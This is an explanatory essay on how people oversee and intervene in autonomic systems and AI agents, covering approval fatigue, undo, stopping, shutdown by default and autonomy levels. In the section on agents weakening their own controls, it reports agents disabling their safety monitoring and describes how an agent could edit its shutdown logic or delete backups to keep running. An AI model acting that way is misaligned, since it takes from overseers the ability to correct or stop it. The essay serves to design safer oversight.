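If tests before release reveal less, overseers have to learn more from watching agents at work. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. In monitoring, one AI model often reads another's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this possible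 are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Invalid justifications like those of Mythos 5 also make monitoring harder, because a monitor that accepts them will let the action through. A fixed limit on actions, such as the shop's cap of 20 servers, holds even if the agent has convinced itself that the shop is a simulation.

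## What operators need in order to step in

A fixed limit can stop an autonomic manager or an AI agent, but someone then has to find out what went wrong and decide what to do. IBM left this job to administrators, and its researchers at Almaden studied what administrators would need to do it well. *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, 2004) describes field studies of people who ran databases and web servers at large service centres in the United States. Pairs of researchers visited for three to five days at a time, usually following one administrator a day, and recorded nearly 200 hours of video.

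The administrators spent a lot of time preparing. They could change live systems only in short maintenance windows, and might spend a week preparing a handful of commands. At one site, a database change passed through a sandbox with no data, a test system with sample data, and an exact replica before it reached the live server. Administrators mostly reacted to failures and rarely watched a screen for signs of trouble. Some had written programs that messaged them when a server went down. In three troubleshooting episodes, they spent about a quarter of the time on obstacles outside the original problem, such as finding the person who controlled access to a server and persuading her to grant it.

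### A missing semicolon

One administrator, Christine, had to move database tables to a new file system on a live server, which she had never done before. Her colleague Mike had notes and scripts from doing it before. They rehearsed on test servers while he checked each command she typed. For each rehearsal, they changed the server names in the scripts by hand. Before the last one, they accidentally deleted a semicolon, and the script produced errors. They stopped it, but several of its commands had already run.

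Christine and Mike tried to delete a faulty table that they thought the script had created, but no such table existed. The database returned error messages that seemed to point to mistakes in their delete command, so they looked up the documentation and tried many other commands. It took them a long time to realize that there was nothing to delete. Returning the system to its starting point so that they could run the corrected script took over an hour.

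The typing error was trivial. Most of the trouble came from a wrong belief about the state of the database, which the error messages seemed to confirm. The rehearsal was still useful, because the mistake happened on a test server.

### Why automation can make management harder

Barrett and colleagues argued that autonomic computing could make such problems worse. People who work with commands mistype them, skip steps or misread the response, and people who work with policies can also write one that the software interprets differently than they intended. For example, if the shop's calendar lists a year-round clearance page as a sale, the ban on restarts during sales will block every patch that needs a restart, and the manager will report no error.

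The other problem is that a policy can lead managers to reconfigure many components, while a command usually changes only one. Even a policy change that the administrator makes correctly can therefore have unintended effects elsewhere. Those effects are harder to trace when some managers control others, and when one person looks after parts that separate specialists used to handle.

These were predictions, because the people in the videotapes were running conventional systems. Google's erased disks and Amazon's missing addresses later supported the warning about scope. In both cases, a small fault in one program affected a whole region or the world.

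### Three questions about a system

An operator has situation awareness when they know what a system is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. Barrett and colleagues took these three questions from research on automated aircraft cockpits.

In one case the researchers cite, an operator reformatted a backup disk, believing that a second backup existed. The second backup had failed long before, and nobody had repaired it. The main database crashed during the reformatting, and a significant amount of data was lost. In a case the researchers saw themselves, a misconfigured firewall blocked traffic between two servers. Each component had its own management screen, so the administrators had to combine information from several tools and experts. A simple drawing of the whole arrangement would have saved them hours. Nobody could keep every detail of such systems in mind, and one administrator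 said "we are lost" if operating them requires it.

### People left to watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation makes situation awareness harder to maintain. It considers industrial plants where computers handle normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases with the least practice.

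Operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, but one who is out of practice may overcorrect and make it oscillate, as the shop's manager does when its gain is too high. Operators also forget what they know about the plant, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

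Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, so constant watching is not a solution. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm therefore has to catch rare faults, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. A person also can't check each decision made by a computer that is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so they can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable.

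Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her five-page paper argues largely from other people's studies and doesn't establish how quickly operators' skills fade. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that specialists in the field often treat variation in how people work as a fault to control, although few of their usual solutions would work without it. Ryan, the storage designer, distrusted his company's database when two server names differed, which is the kind of variation a company would want to keep.

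### Four in the morning at the shop

Suppose the shop installs a software update at midnight that contains a memory leak, a fault that gradually uses up each server's memory. A server can handle 100 requests a second at first, but its capacity falls by 20 requests a second every hour. Customers send a steady 400 requests a second. The manager measures the servers' capacity in every round and rents more servers as it falls.

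| Time | Requests per second each server can handle | Servers running | What customers notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 100 | 4 | Nothing |
| 1:00 | 80 | 5 | Nothing |
| 2:00 | 60 | 7 | Nothing |
| 3:00 | 40 | 10 | Nothing |
| 4:00 | 20 | 20, the most the owners allow | Nothing |
| 4:15 | 15 | 20 | Slow pages; 45,000 requests waiting |
| 4:30 | 10 | 20 | Very slow pages; 180,000 requests waiting |

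The alarm depends on page speed, so it wakes the administrator only after 4:00, when the manager has no remedies left. Assuming no customer gives up, 45,000 requests are waiting if the administrator needs 15 minutes to understand the situation, and four times as many if it takes 30.

An administrator who doesn't know why the manager rented 20 servers could easily make things worse. Four servers normally handle this traffic, so 20 look like a malfunction. Cutting them back to four at 4:15 would leave the shop able to answer only 60 of the 400 requests arriving each second. Raising the cost limit would help only briefly, because the shop needs 27 servers at 4:15 and 40 at 4:30. The right response is to go back to the earlier version of the software, but the administrator won't see that without knowing that each server can handle fewer and fewer requests.

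Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is out of control, and recommended that the automatic equipment also monitor for unusual changes. In the shop, a message at 3:00 that ten servers were doing the work of four would have given the administrator an hour's warning. An administrator renting the servers by hand would probably have noticed the problem even sooner, but would have had to stay up all night.

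### Advice to designers

Barrett and colleagues wanted autonomic systems to make rehearsal easy by letting administrators build test copies, check that the copies still match the live system, write their own tests, and quickly undo a change. They expected people to need many copies, because no single copy imitates everything about a large system. The shop's replica, for example, might reproduce the software exactly but not the customers who arrive during a sale.

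*Human-Aware Computer System Design*, by Bianchini, Martin and colleagues at Rutgers University, provides some evidence for rehearsal. The team had 21 volunteers carry out 43 maintenance and repair tasks on an experimental auction site. They made 42 mistakes, 19 of which reduced the number of requests the site could serve. The researchers then built a system that kept a changed component away from customers until its behaviour matched that of an unchanged one, or an earlier recording. It caught 66 per cent of the mistakes. Two-thirds of the volunteers were graduate students with limited experience, so professionals might make different mistakes. The method also has no reference for comparison when a change is supposed to produce new behaviour. Still, it could improve on ordinary practice, since only 16 per cent of the 51 database administrators who answered the team's survey tested their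 changes on an exact replica.

To support situation awareness, Barrett and colleagues recommended a display that gives administrators a complete enough picture of normal operation, shows several parts of the system at once, and lets them examine any level of detail when something fails. With such a display, the shop's administrator could start at 4:15 from the number of servers, open the capacity of one of them, and compare its decline with the time of the software update. IBM had begun to build such tools. Its Log and Trace Analyzer combined event records from web servers, application servers and databases so that an administrator could follow a problem from one to another.

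*Dealing with Ghosts* (Russell, Maglio and colleagues, 2003) put more emphasis on explanation. It argued that people must be able to understand, review, revise and alter what an autonomic system does. Because the system often acts without being asked, it has to explain what it is doing and why. In the shop, the message "each server handles 80 per cent less than at midnight" would lead the administrator to the cause, while "rented ten servers because traffic needs them" would be true but unhelpful.

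Barrett and colleagues also favoured moving gradually from recommendations to automatic action, as other IBM researchers had proposed. This gives people practice at judging the system's decisions, but it doesn't preserve their ability to make those decisions themselves. Bainbridge proposed letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. The shop's administrator could run the servers by hand for an hour on a quiet morning each month, with the manager ready to take over.

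### Hiding complexity without losing control

IBM's manifesto, by contrast, called hiding complexity the "ultimate goal" of autonomic computing. Horn wrote that the best measure of success would be customers who thought about their computing systems about as often as they thought about their heartbeat. In one of the manifesto's scenarios, a company that provides computing over the internet automates more than 95 per cent of its administration and keeps its administrators for "truly exceptional challenges". Bainbridge expected people to be least prepared in these conditions.

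Part of the conflict disappears because different people need to see different things. The shop's customers never need to know how many servers there are, and its owners may need only the cost and the page speed. The administrator can have a simple screen on ordinary days and all the details in an emergency. Horn wrote mostly about customers and business owners, so his aim is compatible with most of what the Almaden researchers wanted for administrators.

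Even with a better screen, an administrator who has rarely thought about the servers will not know which of a thousand measurements to check when something goes wrong, or what a normal value looks like. Administrators can ignore the system day to day and still be able to step in only if the company pays for regular practice on a system that seems not to need it. This reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Small businesses will find this hardest, because the owner and the administrator may be the same person.

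### Approval fatigue

Researchers also saw early on that a system could ask people too often. In *&lt;username&gt;, I Need You!* (2005), Kaminski, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that delegating a complex task to a system was pointless if it asked for approval at every deviation from the norm. They wanted the system to keep people informed without overwhelming them with detail, and to learn from their answers so it could ask less often. They had not yet built or tested such a system.

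AI agents have made approval fatigue a daily problem. People "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", according to Anthropic, which is quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it had missed.

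Bainbridge's operators lost attention because very little happened. People who supervise agents may have to answer dozens of requests in a session, but dangerous requests are still rare, so both groups spend most of their time looking at things that need no intervention. Asking people more often therefore doesn't keep them alert. The experiment also supports Bainbridge's view that machines should watch for rare faults, although it came from a company promoting its own check.

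People's own accounts suggest that the problem also occurs in real work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 21 per cent said they approved them by default, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. However, 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

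Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not much more careful about approving its actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent did so, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

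Poor approval prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any program.

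Two results suggest that people oversee agents better when they have something meaningful to judge. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which list what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of sensitive action without close review. Users of Claude Code reject only 3 per cent of permission requests, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. They may reject many of those plans because they are unsuitable rather than dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, the difference fits Bainbridge's point that people are better at judging whether a computer's decisions are acceptable overall than at checking each one.

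Operators can still struggle to prevent overreach when they write rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them later, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far. Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. That possibility is a serious problem for Kaminski's proposal that a system should learn from people's answers.

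### Catching up with a long run

An agent that works for hours without asking avoids approval fatigue but leaves its user with a lot to catch up on. Suppose the shop's agent takes 600 actions overnight. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 100 minutes, far longer than the half hour that Bainbridge's operators might spend preparing for a shift, and the user still would not know how the actions fit together.

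The recent surveys recorded how hard people find this work but did not time it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58 per cent of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents, and 69 per cent agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Yet 83 per cent said agents reduced their workload. Barrett and colleagues had expected automation to make normal periods easier and emergencies harder. These developers seem to experience both effects during ordinary work, because every result needs checking.

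It is unclear how many people examine what an agent did along the way. Only 20 per cent of the developers in that survey logged or audited agents' actions, but 67 per cent of those in the survey by Salerno and colleagues checked reasoning traces or logs. The questions differed, and glancing at a trace takes much less work than auditing a run. In the second survey, 73 per cent believed they fully understood what their agents did, although 63 per cent sometimes doubted that the agents were doing what they claimed.

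Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often, whereas Bainbridge expected people to become passive when a machine took over. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. These users seem to have moved from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong, which is closer to what an administrator does.

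They may be able to do this because they learned to program before they had agents. The developers in the survey had used agents for a median of 12 months, so many may resemble the former manual operators whose skills the automated plants still relied on. There are early signs of the problem Bainbridge described for the next generation. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students using coding agents completed more at first but understood the code less well. However, 51 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues already followed a version of Bainbridge's remedy, working without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

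Agents can also hand over control at a bad moment. When Anthropic's automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. By then the user may not have looked at the work for hours, and the next request will probably be one of the hardest to judge. Before approving it, the user needs to know what the agent was trying to do, what the check blocked and why, and what the agent is likely to try next. A record of the tool calls is safer to rely on for the first two than the agent's own summary.

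## Stopping, undoing and limiting delegated authority

An operator who understands what has gone wrong still needs a way to intervene. People usually call this override, a word that covers four powers. An operator can pause a system and let it continue later, stop it permanently, reverse what it has done, or withdraw its authority to act. A system that offers one of these powers may lack the others, and using the wrong one can make the problem worse.

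### A repair stopped at 60 per cent

Suppose a fault has damaged the database table that holds the shop's 100,000 open orders. The autonomic manager closes the checkout and moves the orders to a new table in batches of 1,000, deleting each batch from the old table after copying it. A batch takes one minute, so the repair takes 100 minutes, and the shop loses $100 in sales for every minute the checkout is closed. After 60 minutes, the administrator notices and wants to step in. The new table now holds 60,000 orders and the old one 40,000.

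| Power | What happens to the repair | What the administrator is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The manager finishes its current batch and waits | Orders in two tables, and a closed checkout |
| Stop for good | The manager halts at once, perhaps in the middle of a batch | Orders in two tables, some possibly in both, and nobody working on the repair |
| Reverse | The manager moves 60,000 orders back, which takes 60 minutes | The damaged table, as it was before the repair |
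| Withdraw authority | The database refuses the manager's next command | Orders in two tables, and a manager that can neither finish nor clean up |

If the repair is sound, finishing it will cost the shop another $4,000 in lost sales. Reversing it will cost $6,000 and leave the original fault in place. An abrupt stop could cost more than either. If the administrator needs two hours to work out where every order is, the shop loses $12,000 before anyone resumes the repair. Christine and Mike, two database administrators filmed by IBM's researchers, lost over an hour in this way after they stopped a script that had already run several commands.

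The calculation changes if the repair is faulty. Suppose the manager omits the delivery address from every order it copies. Finishing would damage another 40,000 orders. The manager has deleted the originals, so moving the first 60,000 orders back would not restore their addresses; only a backup could.

Designers can make stopping less risky by building in safe stopping points. The manager could record its progress after every batch and obey a stop command only then. After the command, a faulty repair would damage at most 1,000 more orders, and the administrator would know exactly where the repair had stopped.

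A pause is most useful when nobody yet knows whether the work is sound. OpenAI describes a monitor that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, which gives the user time to decide. But a pause can cause harm when the work can't wait, as with the shop's checkout.

Withdrawing authority matters when work might resume after a stop. Companies often run software that restarts stopped programs, and a second manager might take over an unfinished repair. Neither the restarted manager nor the second one can continue if the database rejects its commands. If the administrator still wants the manager's help in cleaning up, they could withdraw its permission to delete orders but let it read and copy them.

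### Rewind, repair, replay

Restoring a backup reverses a change but also erases everything recorded since the backup was made. If the shop restores last night's database at noon, it loses the morning's orders. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a tool that avoids this loss. Patterson was the Berkeley computer scientist who had objected to hiding a system's workings from its operators. He and Brown tried the tool on an e-mail store, a server that receives and stores users' messages.

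The method has three steps. In the rewind, the storage system returns everything on disk, including the operating system, to an earlier state. The operator then makes the repair, which can be any change. In the replay, software reruns on the repaired system every request users have made since that earlier time.

Replay works only if the tool has recorded what users asked for, because the faulty server may have handled their requests wrongly. Brown and Patterson therefore placed a program between the users and the server to record each request, such as "delete this message", before the server handled it. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter at nine o'clock and finds at eleven that it has been discarding genuine mail. The operator rewinds the server to nine and corrects the filter, and the replay delivers the lost messages.

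The new history may contradict what users have already seen. For example, a message that someone has read might disappear because the corrected filter blocks it. The tool compares what each user originally saw with what the replay produces, and if a message is missing or different, it usually puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. It can also cancel a later deletion that may have depended on the earlier version, and let the user decide again.

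Brown and Patterson tested the tool with simulated traffic from 10,000 users at the busiest time of day. It added about half a second to a typical mail-reading session. They estimated that a 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of recorded requests. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mainly because the tool copied files in a way that let the operator undo the rewind. The storage system's own restore function took eight seconds, but the operator could not reverse it. Replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the requests had first arrived, so half an hour of peak traffic took about 23 minutes to replay and, with the rewind included, would take more than half an hour to undo.

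The test showed the method was feasible, but it involved no human operators. In a 2004 follow-up, Brown, Chung and colleagues had people use the tool. They found that it made the service more dependable but had weaknesses that needed work.

### What has already left the system

An e-mail store is a convenient place to test undo because it mostly receives mail. Brown and Patterson did not try to recall mail that users had already sent over the internet. The same limit applies to payments, shipped parcels and leaked passwords.

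Suppose the shop's manager mistakenly prices kettles at $1 for ten minutes, and 300 customers buy one. Restoring the correct price takes a second. Canceling the orders, refunding the money and apologizing can compensate for the mistake but not undo it, because the customers will still remember that their orders were confirmed. Some mistakes have no adequate compensation. For example, changing a leaked password protects the account from then on, but it can't restore the privacy of messages an intruder has already read.

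A delay can keep an action reversible for longer. When the e-mail server rejected a message, Brown and Patterson's tool immediately notified the sender that delivery had failed but that it would keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator corrected the server's settings in that time, the message could still arrive. After sending the final failure notice, the tool no longer delivered the message, because the sender might already have reacted to the notice. The shop could similarly hold every parcel for an hour before dispatch. Few customers would mind, but the same delay would make a fraud warning useless.

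Barrett and colleagues added that administrators need to know before they give a command whether they can undo it. AI agents could include this information when they ask for approval. For example, "This will delete the only copy of 1,000 orders" is much easier to judge than the command itself.

### Undo in agents that repair cloud systems

Some AI agents can now reverse their own failed repairs. STRATUS, a team of agents that Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, follows a rule called transactional no-regression: a failed repair should leave the system no worse than before. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud computing, compares this rule to a rollback mechanism. If the agents changed a setting in the shop's database and pages became slower, they would restore the old setting before trying something else. Brown and Patterson had wanted to let human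 operators experiment in the same way.

Researchers can test agents of this kind on benchmarks such as *SREGym* (2026), which uses realistic failures in live systems. But the share of problems an agent repairs is weak evidence of how well it can undo its changes, which matters most when a repair fails. An agent that leaves the system unharmed after every failed attempt could have the same repair rate as one that makes the system worse.

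The two kinds of undo also reverse different things. STRATUS rolls back the agents' own actions. Brown and Patterson had rejected reversing operations individually, because the software would need to understand what each one had done, and corrupted data might survive the rollback. Their undo restores the whole disk instead, which avoids both problems but affects everyone who uses the system. They also expected that groups of servers with shared data, which most cloud services run on, might need more sophisticated techniques.

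Blocking an agent's access to unrelated systems may protect those systems better than being able to undo its changes. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) studied AI agents that configure computer networks, and some agents worked through a system that could roll back their changes. But according to the paper, other customers escaped damage mainly because customers' networks were separated, and that separation held in every run. The shop could get similar protection by giving the agent that repairs its product search no access to the order database. Most of the evidence on such safeguards comes from test systems, so it is less clear how well they work in commercial use.

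### Shutting down by default

An off switch works only if someone notices the problem and presses the switch, and the command gets through. In *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, a 2004 paper from the University of Ulster and NASA, Sterritt and Hinchey proposed that a component of an autonomic system should shut down unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. This approach is called apoptotic computing, after apoptosis, the process by which a living cell destroys itself once it stops receiving signals to stay alive.

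One reason to require that a program's permission be renewed regularly is that programs can outlive their purpose. In one case, network operators retired a computer and, a few years later, gave its name to a new machine. The new machine began receiving e-mail meant for the old one, some of it three years old, because other machines had held it until the name reappeared. A program that had waited that long could do harm, for example by using still-valid credentials to install a three-year-old software update. If its permission had to be renewed every day, it would have shut down long before.

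The two arrangements fail in different ways.

| Problem | Off switch | Shutdown by default |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices that the component is misbehaving | It keeps running | It keeps running if software renews the permission automatically |
| The network loses the signal | A dangerous component keeps running | A healthy component shuts down |
| An attacker blocks the signal | The attacker can keep a dangerous component running | The attacker can shut down a healthy one |
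| The component ignores the rule | It keeps running | It keeps running, unless something outside it cuts off its access |

Designers can reduce accidental shutdowns only by accepting a slower response. Suppose the shop's manager needs a permission signal every minute, and the network loses one signal in 100 at random. If the manager shuts down after one missing signal, it will do so by accident about 14 times a day. If it waits for three in a row, accidental shutdowns will happen about once in two years, but a misbehaving manager can continue for up to three minutes after the administrator withdraws permission. Network failures also tend to last, so one long failure could shut down every manager in the company at once, possibly in the middle of repairs.

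A default shutdown, like an off switch, needs safe stopping points. It suits a component whose absence does little harm, such as a program that tunes a database for speed. It is a poor choice for a program that keeps a checkout running, unless a simpler program can take over.

Renewing the permission should also depend on a check of the manager's behaviour. A person who has to renew it every minute will soon do so without thinking, as users of coding agents do with approval requests. Software that renews it needs a real test of that behaviour, because otherwise the signal shows only that the program sending it is still running.

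### Two scales of autonomy

Operators can also limit a system's authority without removing it. Ganek and Corbi described five levels of operation, from basic, in which staff do everything by hand, to autonomic, in which business policy governs the system. At the autonomic level, people monitor the business and change the system's objectives.

Each level also has its own measures of success. At the basic level, a company measures how quickly staff fix problems. At the adaptive level, it measures response times, customer satisfaction and whether the service meets agreed standards. At the autonomic level, it mainly measures business success. That is a poor way to detect a bad repair, even though it is what owners ultimately care about. A botched move of the order table would be obvious from the number of failed orders that afternoon, but might barely affect the year's profit.

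*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the user. This table's comparison with IBM's levels is approximate.

| User's role | In the shop's repair | Nearest IBM level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The administrator plans and directs the repair; the agent helps when asked and suggests steps | Managed or predictive |
| Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the repair, and the administrator can take over at any time | None |
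| Consultant | The agent leads and asks which orders matter most | None |
| Approver | The agent asks only in specified risky situations, such as before deleting a table | Between predictive and adaptive |
| Observer | The agent does the whole repair while the administrator watches | Adaptive or autonomic |

IBM's scale leaves out joint work because it divides decisions between staff and software. It also measures how mature a company's whole computing operation is, and Ganek and Corbi described no procedure for moving back down after a failure. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that designers can make separately for each agent, however capable it is. A very capable agent can operate at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action.

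Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in practice depends largely on the tools an agent can use. An agent with only a calculator can safely work unsupervised all day because it can't do much. The shop's owners could therefore let an agent run unattended if it can only adjust the number of servers, but require an agent with access to the order database to ask before changing anything.

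On this scale, a collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take control. An observer can only watch and use an emergency off switch. The least involved user has the crudest means of intervening, and it could also do the most damage if used partway through a repair. Designers could avoid this by giving observers pause and undo functions too, since neither requires the agent to ask more questions.

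Such scales are much older than AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the levels from Feng and colleagues, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify an agent's level, but offer only early ideas about how to measure it.

### By task, by reversibility or by track record

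The simplest way for owners to choose a level on the scale is by task. They could let an agent restart servers but not change prices, and a permission system such as Progent could enforce this. Everyone can understand such a rule, and an auditor can check it. But it's often hard to tell from a task's name what actions it involves. "Repair the checkout" could mean restarting one program or moving 100,000 orders, and an agent that fails to fix the problem with a restart may then try moving the orders.

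Owners could let an agent take easily reversed actions on its own and require approval for the rest. This focuses people's attention on mistakes that would be hard to undo. With fewer requests to review, people should also be less likely to approve them out of habit.

However, telling which actions are reversible is harder than it sounds. A change to the price of a kettle is easy to reverse until somebody buys one at the new price. Deleting a database is reversible only with a working backup, and Barrett and colleagues cite a case in which an operator relied on a backup that had failed long before. Owners therefore have to consider what could happen before anyone reverses an action, and test that they can reverse it.

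A track record is useful because it is evidence about the agent itself. Trusting an agent more after hundreds of successful repairs also resembles how companies treat new employees. But success at common tasks is weak evidence of success at rare ones. Suppose an agent has completed 190 restarts and ten database changes without doing any damage. If each kind of repair carries a constant risk, the owners can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.6 per cent of restarts do damage, but only that fewer than about 26 per cent of database changes do. The record also loses much of its value when the developer replaces the underlying model. If a person approved every repair, the record partly reflects that person's judgement.

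Reversibility is probably the best starting point for limiting an agent's authority, because owners can assess it before anything goes wrong, whereas the agent's record on rare and dangerous actions will always be short. Limits by task still help keep an agent away from systems it never needs. A good record can justify requiring approval less often for a kind of action the agent has performed hundreds of times, as long as the owners are willing to tighten the requirement again after a failure or a change of model.

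### A stop button in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

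That last condition addresses half-finished repairs. A button that stopped a system in the middle of a batch, with some orders in both tables, would probably not meet it. An overseer with the power to reverse an output may still be unable to undo its effects. If an AI system rejects a job applicant, the overseer can reverse the rejection, but the applicant may already have taken another job.

The Act's definition of high risk depends on what a system is for. Software that rents servers for an online shop would almost certainly fall outside it, while an agent that screened the shop's job applicants would probably fall within it, because the Act's Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

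These requirements do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices.

### When an agent weakens its own controls

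Stop buttons and permission signals can fail if the system they control can interfere with them. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Most designers of autonomic computing assumed that a manager would comply with its controls unless it was broken or under attack. IBM's architecture gave components interfaces through which an administrator could shut them down or send them new policies, but these controls worked only if the component acted on the commands. The assumption was reasonable for managers that followed rules written by engineers. Such a manager could have bugs, but it could not reinterpret an instruction about one thing as permission to do another.

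Brown and Patterson designed an undo system for an e-mail server. They expected that the server might be faulty in ways nobody had foreseen, so they kept the recorded requests and snapshots outside it, where undo would work even if the server malfunctioned. But they trusted the operator, and companies now often give AI agents an operator's access. If that access lets an agent delete the snapshots, the agent can make its other mistakes permanent.

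Researchers in apoptotic computing also recognized that an adaptive robot might learn to ignore a command to destroy itself. Making the robot shut down by default, unless it keeps receiving permission to run, solves this only if the robot can't change the default. If an AI agent can edit the program that counts its missing permission signals, it can keep itself running. It might do this because it has concluded that a shutdown would interrupt an important repair.

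Enforcing the limit at the resource is safer. The shop's database could accept the agent's credentials for only one hour, much as the gate in Goujon's design accepts only short-lived permits. The agent would not need the ability to renew the credentials, edit the monitor or delete the backups. This is inconvenient when the agent's job is to move the monitoring software to a new server, which requires access to it. An administrator could grant access for that job only, keep a second monitor running where the agent can't reach it, and check afterwards that the first one still raises an alarm.

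## Why the movement faded and what survived

Many of these problems of control were still open when IBM's programme lost momentum. In November 2007, six years after the manifesto, IBM announced new products for the "next phase" of autonomic computing. Datamation called IBM, with few exceptions, "the lone champion of this rather esoteric market". Research continued for years afterwards, and much of the automation IBM had described is now routine in cloud data centres, though hardly anyone there calls it autonomic.

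### How IBM built a research field

IBM set out to create an academic discipline as well as a range of products. According to Jeffrey Kephart's June 2011 keynote, IBM's ten-year review of the programme, the company formed a business group for autonomic computing, and in 2002 its research division added a department of about 20 people. About 100 researchers across IBM worked on the subject.

IBM also recruited an advisory board of eight academics and five industry experts, partly to "endorse and legitimize autonomic computing". The board recommended publishing a manifesto in a prominent journal and winning over leading professors, reasoning that the rest of the field would follow if those professors wrote good papers. It also wanted evidence that the interest was not "just IBM hype". IBM took the advice, and Kephart and Chess published *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* in January 2003. The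 first International Conference on Autonomic Computing (ICAC) met in New York in May 2004. The company supported about 100 faculty-years of research through faculty awards and equipment grants. By late 2006, more than 30 universities taught the subject.

By 2011, Kephart had counted over 8,000 papers and over 200 patents on autonomic computing, and nearly 200 conferences or workshops that invited work on it. The field looks weaker when judged by citations. Among the 998 most cited papers, the median had 11 citations, while *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* had 2,595, nearly 9 per cent of the total. Researchers often cite a vision paper just to introduce their topic, so its high count doesn't prove that they were building on one another's results.

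### What the papers left out

Kephart sorted the most cited papers by topic and found that the field had developed unevenly. Research on how people interact with autonomic systems had never been common and "became extinct in 2006", which he labelled "BAD!" on his slide. "Extinct" is an overstatement, since IBM's own Almaden researchers published their study of 16 visits to data centres in 2008. Kephart had searched for the term "autonomic computing" and the name of the conference, so he would also have missed work that used other terms. Still, the field was clearly paying little attention to the people who were supposed to direct its systems.

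Work on self-optimization, mostly performance tuning, had outgrown work on the other three aims. Engineers had made good progress on controlling single components and groups of servers, but still didn't understand how multiple feedback loops interacted. Few prototypes pursued more than one aim. Kephart also found no work that applied the principles of the autonomic nervous system, but he didn't mind because the analogy had helped IBM describe what it wanted.

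The advisory board warned IBM early about several of these gaps. When the company presented its research, the board asked for more work on self-healing, self-protection and human interaction. All three were still on Kephart's list of needs in 2011.

### Why an aim without a measure falls behind

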